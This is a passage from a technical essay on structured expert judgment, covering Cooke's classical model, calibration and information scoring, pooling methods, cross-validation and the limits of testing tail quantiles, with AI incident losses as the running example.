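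With 20 seed questions, a perfect expert would have 1, 9, 9 and 1 true values in the four bins. Suppose that an expert has 2, 8, 8 and 2. Then I(s;p) is 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45), which comes to 0.139 − 0.094, or about 0.044. Multiplying by 2N = 40 gives 1.78, and a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 1.78 with probability 0.62. Other records give very different scores:

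| True values in the four bins | Share inside the 90% range | 2N × I(s;p) | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 90% | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 80% | 1.78 | 0.62 |
| 1, 8, 8, 3 | 80% | 2.82 | 0.42 |
| 0, 8, 8, 4 | 80% | 7.32 | 0.06 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 60% | 12.45 | 0.006 |

The three middle rows have the same hit rate, but the score drops tenfold when all four misses are on the high side. That is useful for severe incidents, where these misses matter most. However, the score is not very sensitive to a moderate error in the tail. In the third row, the true value exceeded the expert's "95th percentile" three times in 20, as expected of an 85th percentile, yet the score is still fairly good at 0.42. Checking a 99th percentile would take many more seed questions.

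Small differences between scores mean little. Hanea and Nane describe two imaginary experts who gave identical ranges for ten seed questions and differed only in four medians. One expert's four medians were exactly right, but that expert scored 0.39 and the other 0.83, because a true value equal to the median counts in the bin below it. The chi-square distribution is also a poor approximation with only ten questions.

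### The information score

An expert can be well calibrated and still know little, so the model also rewards concentrated distributions. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest interval that contains all the experts' percentiles and, for a seed question, the true value. The analyst then extends this interval at each end by an "overshoot", usually 10% of its length. The result is the background range. If rₖ is the share of the background range that lies in an expert's bin k, the information score for the question is

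I(p;r) = Σ pₖ × ln(pₖ/rₖ)

The information score is the relative entropy of the expert's distribution with respect to a flat one. The analyst assumes that probability is spread evenly within each bin and averages the score over the seed questions. On a background from 0 to 100, Hanea and Nane calculate 0.55 for an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70, and 1.14 for one who answers 40, 50 and 60, so halving the width roughly doubles the score in this case. But an expert who answers 15, 17 and 75 gets 1.15 despite a range three times as wide as the second expert's, because nearly half of the probability lies between 15 and 17.

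The choice of background strongly affects information scores for losses. Suppose one expert gives $1 million, $10 million and $100 million for the cost of an incident, and another gives $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion. On a flat background in dollars, the low expert's information score is 4.55 and the high expert's is 0.52, because the low expert's whole range is tiny next to $10 billion. If the two were equally well calibrated and the analyst weighted them by this question alone, the low expert would get about 90% of the weight just for expecting smaller losses. On a log-uniform background, which is flat in orders of magnitude, both score 0.55. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, advises using the log-uniform background when people reason in orders of magnitude, and it would be the right choice for AI losses.

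The background range also sets a maximum loss. In this example, the highest 95th percentile is $10 billion. With a 10% overshoot on the log scale, the range ends at about $25 billion, and any larger loss has a probability of zero. Cooke chose a measure of spread that is insensitive to the tails because experts' answers contain so little information about them. That choice is reasonable for weighting experts, but it makes the model's distributions a bad source for a 99th percentile.

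### Weights and the cutoff

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score if the calibration score is at least a cutoff α, and zero otherwise. The analyst scales the weights to add up to 1 and uses them to average the experts' distributions into a linear pool.

In the table of calibration scores, the expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 has a calibration score of 0.62 and an information score of 0.55. The expert with counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4 gives ranges half as wide, and has a calibration score of 0.006 and an information score of 1.14. Multiplying each expert's two scores gives 0.62 × 0.55 = 0.341 and 0.006 × 1.14 = 0.007. The second expert therefore gets 2% of the weight, or nothing if the cutoff is 0.05. Without a cutoff, the second expert would need an information score about a hundred times the first's to get equal weight. Cooke reports that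 information scores within a panel typically vary by a factor of less than three, while calibration scores vary by several orders of magnitude, so calibration nearly always determines the weights.

Analysts can fix the cutoff at a conventional level such as 0.05 or 0.01, set it low enough that every expert receives some weight, or choose the value that gives the combined distribution the highest product of calibration and information on the seed questions. This last option, called optimisation, usually gives weight to only one or two experts.

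An expert can receive a large weight despite being poorly calibrated. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, reanalysed 45 published studies and found that 75% of their 453 experts had calibration scores below 0.05. In a study of political violence, all 15 experts who answered every seed question scored below 0.001. The optimised cutoff was about 0.00002, and one expert received 98% of the weight for being the least badly calibrated. Hanea and Nane suggest that when a whole panel is this poorly calibrated, equal weights will probably work better than adjusting the test to keep performance weights.

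Experts with zero weight still have some influence, because their percentiles help to set the background range. Hanea and Nane say that in most cases other experts have already contributed what the zero-weight experts know. This is less reassuring for tail quantiles, because if only one expert on the panel has thought of a particular kind of catastrophe and that expert falls below the cutoff, the combined distribution leaves that catastrophe out.

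### Why an honest answer pays, in the long run

A scoring rule is strictly proper if experts get their best expected score only by stating what they really believe. The product of calibration and information has this property asymptotically, as the number of seed questions grows, for experts who regard the questions as independent. With 10 or 20 seed questions, the guarantee is only approximate. The rule also needs a cutoff, because the information score has no upper limit and, with finitely many questions, the calibration score never reaches exactly zero. Without a cutoff, an expert could in principle make up for very poor calibration with extremely narrow ranges. The theory doesn't determine where to put the cutoff.

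The usual scoring rules score one question at a time. Nane and Cooke (2024) argue in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* that rules which reward honesty on each question don't necessarily reward quality. In their example, two forecasters each give a probability of rain for 1,000 days, using the same ten probabilities equally often. One is perfectly calibrated, so it rains on 5% of the "5%" days, 15% of the "15%" days and so on. For the other, it rains on 1% of the days with forecasts below one half and 99% of the days with forecasts above it. The badly calibrated forecaster gets the better Brier score (a standard measure based on squared error, where lower is better), with 0.18 against 0.34.

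Nane and Cooke take this as a reason to score calibration separately. The second forecaster's numbers would mislead anyone who took them at face value. But someone who knew that forecaster's record could read every forecast below one half as "1%" and every one above it as "99%", and would then have much better forecasts than the calibrated forecaster can offer. A method that gives a poorly calibrated expert zero weight can therefore discard real knowledge.

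### Seed questions that share a cause

The chi-square formula treats the seed questions as independent, but they often aren't. If a widely used AI agent malfunctions in March, it could raise the first quarter's incident count, fraud losses and number of lawsuits. Experts who had given sensible ranges for each would miss on all three because of that one event.

Calleo simulated this problem. When 20 seed questions had a strong common driver, about a quarter of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, instead of the expected 5%. With 100 such questions, the share rose to 68%, because related questions add much less evidence than the formula assumes.

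One correction is to replace N with a smaller effective number of questions. In a study of oil markets and economic growth, Calleo estimated that 20 seed questions carried about as much information as 11 independent ones. The same reduction in the worked example would raise the score for counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4 from 0.006 to about 0.08, enough to pass a cutoff of 0.05. The estimate depends on assumptions about how the questions are related, because one set of answers isn't enough to fully separate a shared surprise from a shared bias. In Calleo's simulations, the correction didn't improve the combined forecasts and sometimes made them slightly worse. It is more useful for deciding whether an expert is badly calibrated than for setting weights.

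### Averaging distributions or averaging quantiles

For each possible loss, a linear pool takes the weighted average of the experts' probabilities that the actual loss will be lower. Quantile averaging separately averages the experts' 5th percentiles, medians and 95th percentiles. It is simpler because it needs no assumption about the shape of the distributions between the percentiles, but it can give a very different tail.

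Consider the low and the high expert again, with medians of $10 million and $1 billion and 95th percentiles ten times as large. Suppose that both have lognormal distributions and equal weight. For losses, it makes sense to average the quantiles on a log scale:

| | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Chance of a loss above $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low expert | $1 million | $10 million | $100 million | Almost zero |
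| High expert | $100 million | $1 billion | $10 billion | 5% |
| Quantile average (log scale) | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion | 0.05% |
| Linear pool | $1.7 million | $100 million | $6 billion | 2.5% |

The pool's 95th percentile is about $6 billion. The low expert has half the weight and sees almost no chance of a loss that large, so the pool's 95th percentile is the loss that the high expert sees a 10% chance of exceeding. The quantile average has a 95th percentile of only $1 billion, and its probability of a loss above $10 billion is one-fiftieth of the pool's. It is centred on $100 million, which is the low expert's 95th percentile and the high expert's 5th.

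*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) explains the difference mathematically. The variance of an equally weighted pool is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their means, so disagreement makes the pool wider. The variance of a quantile average is never more than the average of the experts' variances, and it doesn't depend on how far apart their means are. Two experts who both gave $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion would produce the same quantile average as the two in the table, who differ by a factor of a hundred.

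A third method, log-linear pooling, multiplies the experts' densities instead of adding them. In this example it gives the same result as averaging the quantiles on a log scale. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, note that it can put most of the probability on values that no expert thinks likely. They also note that if any expert gives a value zero probability, the group does too, so one panel member who considered a $10 billion loss impossible could rule it out for everybody.

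Cooke tested quantile averaging on 49 studies conducted since 2006, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Each combined distribution got a calibration score, as if it were another expert:

| Method | Studies with a score below 5% | Studies with a score below 0.1% | Mean information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile averaging | 28 | 15 | 1.03 |
| Linear pool, performance weights | 3 | 1 | 1.01 |
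| Linear pool, equal weights | 2 | 1 | 0.49 |

If all the combinations had been perfectly calibrated, two or three of the 49 should have scored below 5% by chance. Quantile averages scored that low more than ten times as often. In one study on oil, the equal-weight pool scored 0.88 and the quantile average scored about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. This comparison is fair because neither method uses the answers to the seed questions. The good result for performance weights is less convincing because Cooke used the same seed questions to set the weights and to score the result. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes this objection to an earlier comparison by Cooke and Goossens. Separate evidence is needed to show whether performance weights beat equal weights on new questions.

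The test also used plain averages of the quantiles, not averages of their logarithms. For the low and high experts, the plain average of the 95th percentiles is about $5 billion, close to the pool's figure, but the average 5th percentile is $50 million, thirty times the pool's. Cooke's results therefore don't directly measure how well log-scale averaging would do on losses. But the mathematical reason for the overconfidence applies on either scale, and on the log scale it shortens the upper tail, which matters most to an analyst of severe incidents.

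Quantile averaging is appropriate for interpolation. Suppose an expert gives one distribution for AI losses in 2027 and another for 2029, and the analyst needs one for 2028. Averaging the quantiles gives a distribution between the two. Pooling them could give a distribution wider than either, as if one of the two applied to 2028 but the analyst didn't know which.

### Widening the ranges instead of discounting the expert

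If an expert's errors follow a pattern, the analyst can correct them and keep the expert. This is the idea behind the Bayesian method that Clemen and Lichtendahl applied to the seven space-debris experts. Their model describes an expert with three numbers: a multiplier β for the median, and multipliers αL and αU for the distances from the median to the lower and upper bounds. If the expert states L, M and U, the corrected percentiles are

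5th percentile = β × M − αL × (M − L)

median = β × M

95th percentile = β × M + αU × (U − M)

The analyst starts by assuming almost nothing about the multipliers, then updates on the expert's past answers, giving more probability to combinations of multipliers that would have made the true values likely and less to the others. This gives a distribution for each multiplier, and the corrected forecast averages over these distributions.

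One of the seven experts had estimated how many tracked objects entered orbit in each of 26 years. Eighteen of the true values fell outside the expert's 90% ranges, 12 below and 6 above. Cooke's formula gives this record a calibration score of about 7 in a trillion, so the classical model would give the expert almost no weight if anyone else on the panel were reasonably calibrated. Clemen and Lichtendahl estimated the expert's multipliers as β = 0.41, αL = 2.07 and αU = 7.73. For a later year, the expert gave 572, 712 and 865. With these multipliers, the corrected upper bound is 0.41 × 712 + 7.73 × (865 − 712), or about 1,475. The full calculation, which allows for uncertainty in the multipliers, corrects the three values to 2, 335 and 1,490.

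A hierarchical version of the model treats the seven experts as a sample from a population. Each expert's record then helps to estimate the others' multipliers, and the analyst can correct the answers of a new expert who has no record. For example, the model changes a new expert's answers of 400, 450 and 500 to 38, 417 and 1,202. This would be attractive for AI risk, where few experts have a record of any length, but the sample would have to consist of AI specialists.

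The correction also depends on experts not reacting to it. The statistician Leonard Savage warned in 1971 that if experts suspect the analyst of tempering their judgments, both may be "on the escalator to perdition", presumably because the experts will adjust their answers in advance. Clemen and Lichtendahl admit they have no strong counterargument, but believe most experts would prefer to be calibrated.

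For severe losses, the assumed shape of the tail is a more serious problem. The model gives the top 5% of the distribution an exponential tail, which thins out quickly. If an expert gives a median of $10 million and a 95th percentile of $100 million, and needs no correction, the exponential tail puts the 99th percentile at about $116 million. A lognormal distribution with the same median and 95th percentile puts it at $260 million. Using the expert's record can improve the 95th percentile, but the 99th still depends on which curve the analyst picks.

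## What panels tested on known answers show

Every study that uses the classical model includes seed questions, so it also records how well working experts judge quantities in their own field. Cooke and his colleagues at Delft University of Technology have collected these records since about 1990. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) describes the first 45 panels, whose 521 experts gave about 67,000 probability distributions. Panels on volcanoes and dams supplied more than 40% of the distributions and nuclear panels another 30%, while smaller panels covered subjects such as bank losses, space debris and falls from ladders. Clients who needed the answers paid for nearly all of the panels. By 2025 the collection had 107 panels, with an average of 11 experts and 14 seed questions each (Cooke, 2025, *Wisdom or Madness*).

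Most of these experts were badly calibrated. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, 2025) analysed 6,864 answers to seed questions from the 49 panels run since 2006. Only 27% of the 530 experts had a calibration score above 0.05, close to the 25% in Calleo's reanalysis. More of the same experts, 58% and 62%, passed two other statistical tests that are less sensitive to the tails. This suggests that many experts are tolerably calibrated in the middle of their distributions but badly calibrated in the tails.

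Lin and Bier (2008), in *A study of expert overconfidence*, used the older Delft data, with roughly 5,000 stated 90% ranges. They found that overconfidence differed significantly between studies, between experts in the same study, and between questions put to the same experts. Some questions had several true values because the same quantity had been measured more than once, which let Lin and Bier check whether the questions experts missed were really harder. Much of the difference between questions seemed to be noise. If most of a panel misses a question about last quarter's losses from AI fraud, the reason may be an unusual quarter rather than an unusually hard question.

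Lin and Bier concluded that experts differ enough to justify giving them different weights. Lin and Wang, in *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations*, used a different measure of calibration and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that experts varied less than questions or chance outcomes did, so screening experts with seed questions would probably help little. The two findings are compatible because differences between experts can be real but small compared with the noise in a short test.

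Expertise in a technical field doesn't seem to protect people from overconfidence. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, about both the IT industry and the university. The two groups were about equally overconfident. The researchers cite a rule of thumb from earlier research that people's 90% ranges contain the truth about half the time.

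### Misses above the range and below it

For severe incidents, a true value above the 95th percentile is a much worse surprise than one below the 5th, but the usual summaries count both kinds of miss together. Rongen and colleagues measure overconfidence by adding the misses at both ends and dividing by the number expected, and Cooke records only whether the true value fell inside or outside the 90% range.

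How often the true value falls above a panel's range rather than below it could make a large difference. Suppose a panel's 90% ranges contain the true value 40% of the time. If the misses divide evenly, the true value exceeds the stated 95th percentile in 30% of cases, so that figure is really a 70th percentile. If the true value is above the range in three-quarters of the misses, the figure is a 55th percentile. If it is below the range in all of them, the stated 95th percentile is too cautious because the true value never exceeds it.

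Experts sometimes err on the high side. The space-debris expert whose answers Clemen and Lichtendahl corrected had twice as many true values below the 90% ranges as above them. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. Their medians averaged 533, and the true number was 200. So an analyst can't assume that experts on AI incidents will underestimate losses, or correct for it in advance. The Delft data are public, so it would be easy to count the true values above the 95th percentiles separately. The 49 recent panels answered 580 seed questions, so a well-calibrated combined distribution should have about 29 such values.

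### Nine experts on aircraft losses

Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues, in *Improving expert forecasts in reliability*, measured what each step of an elicitation adds. In 2017 the Australian Department of Defence wanted to know how many aircraft of a new type, called the "Skua" in the study, it would lose over their lifetime. Australia had never flown the type, but a foreign air force had, so the experts answered questions like "If the foreign force loses this many to aircrew inexperience, how many would Australia lose?" There were 17 such questions, plus 14 usable seed questions about topics such as equipment failure and weather. The experts used the four-step format, and the analysts rescaled the answers to 90% ranges.

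The nine experts first answered by email. The median expert's ranges contained 5 of the 14 true values, or 36%, and only one expert had a calibration score above 0.05. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted who did well, but nine people are too few to settle that.

The 90% range of an equal-weight linear pool contained 13 of the 14 true values (93%), more than any individual expert's did. It did so because it was much wider, covering on average 63% of the span of all the experts' answers, compared with 31% for the median expert. Nine narrow ranges in different places combine into a wide one, which works as long as the experts don't all miss the same questions. In the larger Delft data, Cooke found that experts on the same panel tended to put their medians on the same side of the truth, but that their ranges missed the same questions much less consistently.

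The pool's range missed the true value only once, by being too low, and the analysts had caused the miss. The seed question asked for a count with a fixed maximum, and the true value was that maximum. The analysts had moved the experts' answers below the maximum so that the software could fit continuous distributions, which guaranteed that the true value would be above every expert's range. The same thing could happen with a question about AI incidents whose answer has a natural maximum, such as the share of hospitals that an outage affects.

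Next, the experts discussed their answers in two workshops and privately revised them. Eight of the nine became better calibrated, with a median gain of 18 percentage points in the share of true values inside their ranges, or two to three more values. But six of the nine still had calibration scores below 0.05. The pool hardly changed, and again contained 13 of the 14 values. So discussion added little to calibration for an analyst who was going to pool the answers anyway.

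It also helped the experts name more than 207 factors that might raise or lower the losses, and discover that one target question had two equally valid readings. The team then split that question in two. Because "AI incident" is so loosely defined, finding such an ambiguity could matter more than any improvement in the ranges.

Performance weights helped before the discussion and less clearly after it. In the first round, they raised the combined score (calibration times information) from 0.41 for the equal-weight pool to between 0.55 and 0.71, depending on the version. The hit rate stayed at 93%, and most of the gain came from narrower ranges. In the second round, all four weighted pools scored lower than in the first, and two scored below the equal-weight pool, even though the analysts used the same seed questions to set the weights and score the results.

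### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

The Australian team followed the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Experts study the questions, give private estimates, see how these compare with everyone else's, discuss the differences with a facilitator, and give a second private estimate. They don't have to reach a consensus. The analyst combines the second estimates mathematically, usually with equal weights, so any remaining disagreement widens the combined distribution.

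Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed Delphi in the 1950s, and the name now covers many variants. Typically, experts fill in questionnaires without meeting, receive a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. Many versions aim for consensus. Anonymity protects junior members from pressure from senior ones. But answers can converge either because people have learned something or because they would rather not stand out, and readers can't tell which from a summary of the numbers.

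In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts settle their disagreements through discussion. Anthony O'Hagan, whose course experiments appeared earlier, developed it with the statistician Jeremy Oakley. The experts first make private judgments, then compare and debate them. At the end they agree on a single distribution, which should represent what a rational and impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, even if it differs from their personal views. This lets the group take a lone expert's argument about a catastrophe seriously if it is a good one. But the result depends heavily on the facilitator and on who argues best, and without seed questions the group's accuracy can't be scored.

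Cooke and Goossens reject agreement among experts as a goal of elicitation. They argue that experts come to agree through science itself, and that an elicitation can't replace that process. The parties can, however, agree on how to combine the answers before anyone knows the result. Cooke and Goossens contrast this approach with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on earthquake hazards, which aimed to represent the whole expert community. Under that guidance, an analyst with a panel of five might give an outlier a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5.

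For a tail quantile, this choice can matter more than anything the experts say. Suppose that four of five experts see practically no chance of an AI incident that costs more than $10 billion next year, and the fifth sees a 30% chance:

| Rule for combining | Weight of the fifth expert | Combined chance of a loss above $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1/5 | 6% |
| Weight by how typical the view is | 1/100 | 0.3% |
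| Performance weights, fifth expert below the cutoff | 0 | Practically zero |
| Performance weights, only the fifth expert above the cutoff | 1 | 30% |

Only under the first and last rules is the 95th percentile above $10 billion.

Agreement among the other four is weak evidence that they are right. In 40 panels with at least ten experts and ten seed questions, Cooke measured how often each expert's ranges hit and missed on the same questions as the other members' ranges, and compared this agreement with the expert's calibration. The experts who agreed most with their colleagues were better calibrated than the rest on panels that were well calibrated overall, but worse calibrated on panels that were poorly calibrated. An observer who doesn't already know how well calibrated a panel is therefore learns little from its consensus.

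### Do the weights work on new questions?

Performance weights almost always outscore equal weights when the same seed questions are used both to set the weights and to score the result. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) found that performance weights did better in 32 of 33 studies run between 2006 and 2015, with a combined score typically 3.4 times as high.

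Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether performance weights also beat equal weights on questions that weren't used to set them, and whether they encourage experts to answer each question honestly. To test the first, Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable would occur about one time in five.

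In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) argued that leaving out one question is unfair to performance weights because it favours the experts who did badly on that question. Cooke later illustrated this with a coin. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and another at 20%, and ten tosses give five heads and five tails. Both did equally well, so each gets half the weight, and the pool puts the chance of tails at 50%. If the analyst leaves out one of the tails, the first expert seems four times as good as the second and gets 80% of the weight. The pool's chance of tails drops to 32%, and the analyst then tests it on the tail that was left out. Leaving out a head likewise lowers the pool's chance of heads to 32%.

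The coin-toss example is a weaker objection to Clemen's test than it appears, because it assumes exactly five heads and five tails. When tosses are independent, the other nine give no information about the tenth, and over many sets of ten tosses each left-out prediction gets a fair test. Some bias could remain, because Clemen's test scores all the left-out predictions together and the calibration score isn't a simple average. A stronger objection is that with so few seed questions, removing one can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more.

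In his own test, Cooke split each study's seed questions in half and used each half to set the weights for the other. Thirteen studies had enough seed questions, and performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. Cooke gives the probability of this happening by chance as 0.0012, but that is the probability of 21 or more wins. The probability of 20 or more is 0.0047, which is still strong evidence, although the two halves of a study share the same experts and so aren't really separate trials.

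Other researchers got mixed results. In *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, Lin and Cheng (2009) left out one question at a time, as Clemen had. They found no significant difference between performance weights and equal weights in 40 of the older studies, although an earlier analysis of 28 had favoured performance weights. Colson and Cooke point out that some of Lin and Cheng's figures don't match those from the standard software.

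Colson and Cooke made the most thorough comparison, using code by Eggstaff, who had tested older studies with every possible split. They focused on splits that use 80% of the seed questions to set the weights. With ten seed questions, there are 45 ways to choose eight. The program calculates the weights from each set of eight, scores both pools on the remaining two questions, and averages the scores across all 45 splits. The performance-weighted pool scored better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies, and the performance-weighted pool scored better in 42 of them.

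The advantage of performance weights is much smaller on new questions than on the ones that set the weights. On new questions, their combined score was typically 1.44 times that of equal weights in the 33 studies and 1.63 times in the 49. This advantage comes entirely from narrower ranges. In the 49 studies, the average calibration score on new questions was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights, where a perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5. The information score was roughly twice as high for performance weights, which corresponds to ranges about half as wide. The combined score is the product of the two, so a calibration score about a fifth lower and an information score twice as high make it about 1.6 times as large.

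Whether that is an improvement depends on what the ranges are for. A volcano observatory deciding whether to evacuate a village has good reason to want a range half as wide. An insurer or regulator who asks about the 95th percentile of AI losses mainly wants to avoid a figure that is too low, and these results give them no reason to prefer performance weights. The test is also a weak check on the upper tail. With two test questions per split, even a perfect 95th percentile would be exceeded only once in every ten splits, so the test would usually fail to detect a pool whose upper quantiles are moderately too low.

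### When the advantage disappears

Results varied widely around the average. Across the 33 studies, the combined score of performance weights ranged from 0.44 to 7.5 times that of equal weights. Neither the number of experts nor the number of seed questions predicted which studies would do well. The quality of the best expert mattered most. Performance weights typically scored 1.54 times as high as equal weights when that expert's calibration score was above 0.05, but only 1.14 times as high when it was below, because a panel without well-calibrated experts has hardly anyone to give more weight to.

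The advantage is also unreliable when the weights are based on very few answers. When Colson and Cooke set the weights using only 30% or 40% of the seed questions, usually three to five questions, performance weights did better in just 20 of the 33 studies, which could easily be chance.

Even with more questions, the weights can be unstable. One study of ice sheets and sea-level rise had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. There are 560 ways to choose 13 of the 16 questions to set the weights, and eight experts received some weight in at least one of them. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation therefore supports the method in general but can't validate the particular weights in any one study. Someone who commissions a single panel on AI losses needs to know about those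 particular weights, and could ask the analyst to report how much they change when a few seed questions are removed.

### Luck or skill

Equal weighting makes most sense if experts' scores differ only by luck. Cooke and colleagues call this the random expert hypothesis and test it by shuffling the panel's answers to each seed question among imaginary experts, so that each has a mixture of real experts' answers. If the hypothesis is true, the real panel's scores should look like those of the shuffled panels. But if some experts are consistently good and others consistently bad, shuffling will blend their answers, and scores will differ more within the real panel than within the shuffled ones.

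Cooke and colleagues shuffled each of the 49 panels 1,000 times. By luck alone, the experts' average calibration score should have exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled results in two or three panels, but it did so in 20. They estimate that luck alone may explain the differences between experts' scores in about a fifth of panels, and they overwhelmingly reject that hypothesis for the 49 panels as a whole. Shuffling was worse at reproducing the real panels' lowest scores than their highest, which suggests that consistently bad experts stand out more clearly than consistently good ones. That would favour using seed questions to exclude a panel's worst members over using them to find its single best member.

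An expert who was tired or hurried throughout the interview would do badly on all the seed questions, and shuffling would not distinguish this from a lasting difference between experts. The test also doesn't show that the experts who do better on the seed questions do better on the target questions. If the seed questions are about next month's incident counts and the target is a loss larger than any so far, the skill may not carry over.

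### Best guesses

For clients who want only a best guess, taking the median of the experts' pooled distributions worked better in the Delft data than averaging their medians. Cooke and colleagues compared the two methods on 570 seed questions. The error from averaging medians was typically 1.46 times that of the equal-weight pool and 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted pool. They describe these figures as error reductions of 46% and 65%, but the ratios correspond to reductions of 32% and 39%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from pooling the distributions, and performance weighting reduces the equal-weight pool's error by only about a tenth.

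The salmonella question shows why. A few experts gave very high medians, which raised the average to 533, while the medians of both pools stayed close to the true value of 200. This happens often because experts' errors have a very long tail. Cooke looked at about 10,000 best guesses and found that the average percentage error did not converge as more guesses were added, because occasionally a new one was wrong by a huge factor. One averaged forecast was wrong by eight orders of magnitude.

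Adding people to the panel doesn't solve this. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, reports that larger and more diverse panels are better calibrated when they give probabilities, but that their averaged best guesses are worse, because each new member adds another chance of an enormous error. A survey that asks hundreds of AI researchers for their best guess of next year's losses and publishes the average would have this problem. Asking each of them for three quantiles takes longer, but would produce a better estimate even if a best guess is all that's needed.

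### What the weights cost

Finding good seed questions is most of the extra work. The ice-sheet team spent more time agreeing on the best set than coming up with the questions, and Cooke and colleagues advise having a subject specialist on the team. Interviews also take longer, and the analyst must be able to explain p-values and information scores to clients, who may have to explain them to their superiors. Because experts get tired, each seed question takes the place of a target question.

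A panel can also lose members who have seen the answers to the seed questions. The Australian study began its second round with 20 experts, but 11 of them had seen or already knew a source for at least one seed answer. Some had misread the instructions and followed links they were supposed to avoid. The team excluded all 11 from the scored analysis, which left nine. An online panel of AI experts would be at least as exposed to this problem, since any of them could ask a chatbot. Questions about the near future avoid it, if the answers are known in time.

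Equal weights may be good enough for many clients. In *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) added performance weights to an IDEA study of the Great Barrier Reef. They concluded that performance weights can improve the result, but that nobody can promise this in advance. They say 5 to 12 people are typically enough for an equal-weight pool, with diminishing returns after that. They see testing the combined distribution as the main benefit of seed questions, whichever weights the analyst chooses. A panel could therefore answer seed questions, use equal weights, and publish how often the true values exceeded its 95th percentiles.

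## The mathematics of checking and extending tail quantiles

With the usual number of seed questions, counting how often the true values exceeded an expert's 95th percentiles is a weak test of calibration in the tail. The 49 panels run since 2006 had between 7 and 21 seed questions each, according to *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, an appendix to the comparison by Cooke and colleagues. With 14 questions, the average for the whole Delft collection, a perfectly calibrated expert would have an average of 14 × 0.05 = 0.7 true values above the 95th percentile, and the chance of having none is 0.95¹⁴, or 49%. If another expert's "95th percentile" is really an 85th, true values exceed it three times as often as they should, but the chance of having none is still 0.85¹⁴, or 10%.

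An analyst might distrust any expert for whom three or more true values fall above the stated 95th percentile. That rule would reject 3% of perfectly calibrated experts, but only 35% of experts whose stated 95th percentile is really an 85th. With 50 seed questions, far more than any panel in the appendix used, and a threshold of six or more, those figures would be 4% and 78%.

Further out, the numbers grow quickly. The chance of at least one value above a true quantile at level q in n independent questions is 1 − qⁿ:

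| Quantile | Chance that 14 questions show no value above it | Questions for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 95th | 49% | 59 |
| 99th | 87% | 299 |
| 99.9th | 99% | 2,995 |

The last column also gives the number of questions an expert must answer, with no true value above the stated quantile, to support the stated level. If no true value exceeds any of 299 stated 99th percentiles, the analyst can conclude with 95% confidence that the real chance of exceeding them is at most 1%. If there are only 14 questions and no true value exceeds the stated percentile, the analyst can conclude only that the chance is below about 19%.

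A short test can show that an expert is overconfident more easily than it can show that one is well calibrated. If a perfectly calibrated expert answered 14 questions, two or more true values would fall above the expert's 99th percentiles less than 1% of the time, so that result would be good evidence of overconfidence. A short test would also have been enough to reveal overconfidence in the business students, who had 46% surprises.

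### Questions that fail together

All of this assumes that the questions are independent. The appendix defends this assumption by arguing that the decision maker wants experts who don't need to learn from the elicitation. That argument addresses experts who widen their later ranges after seeing some answers, but not seed questions whose answers share a cause.

Suppose that an expert gives 99th percentiles for 299 kinds of AI loss next year. In nine years out of ten nothing exceeds them, and in the tenth, a bad year, each loss has a 10% chance of doing so. Each 99th percentile is exactly right, because 0.1 × 0.1 is 1%. But the expert has a 90% chance of seeing no exceedances at all, instead of the intended 5%, and a 10% chance of seeing about 30. If ρ is the correlation between any two questions' exceedances, the share of values above the quantile is as uncertain as it would be with

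N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent questions. Here ρ is 0.09, so the 299 questions are worth about 11. Adding more questions about the same year would never bring the figure above 11, so the analyst has to wait for more years.

Adding experts doesn't help either, because they all answer the same questions. Eleven experts who answer 14 questions give 154 upper quantiles, but only 14 true values to compare them with. Forecasts that overlap in time have a similar problem. If a panel forecasts the coming 12 months' losses every quarter, one disaster affects four forecasts in a row. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes a standard correction for comparing two forecasters, which adds the covariances between neighbouring score differences to the variance. This correction usually makes an apparent lead less convincing.

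### Scoring a quantile

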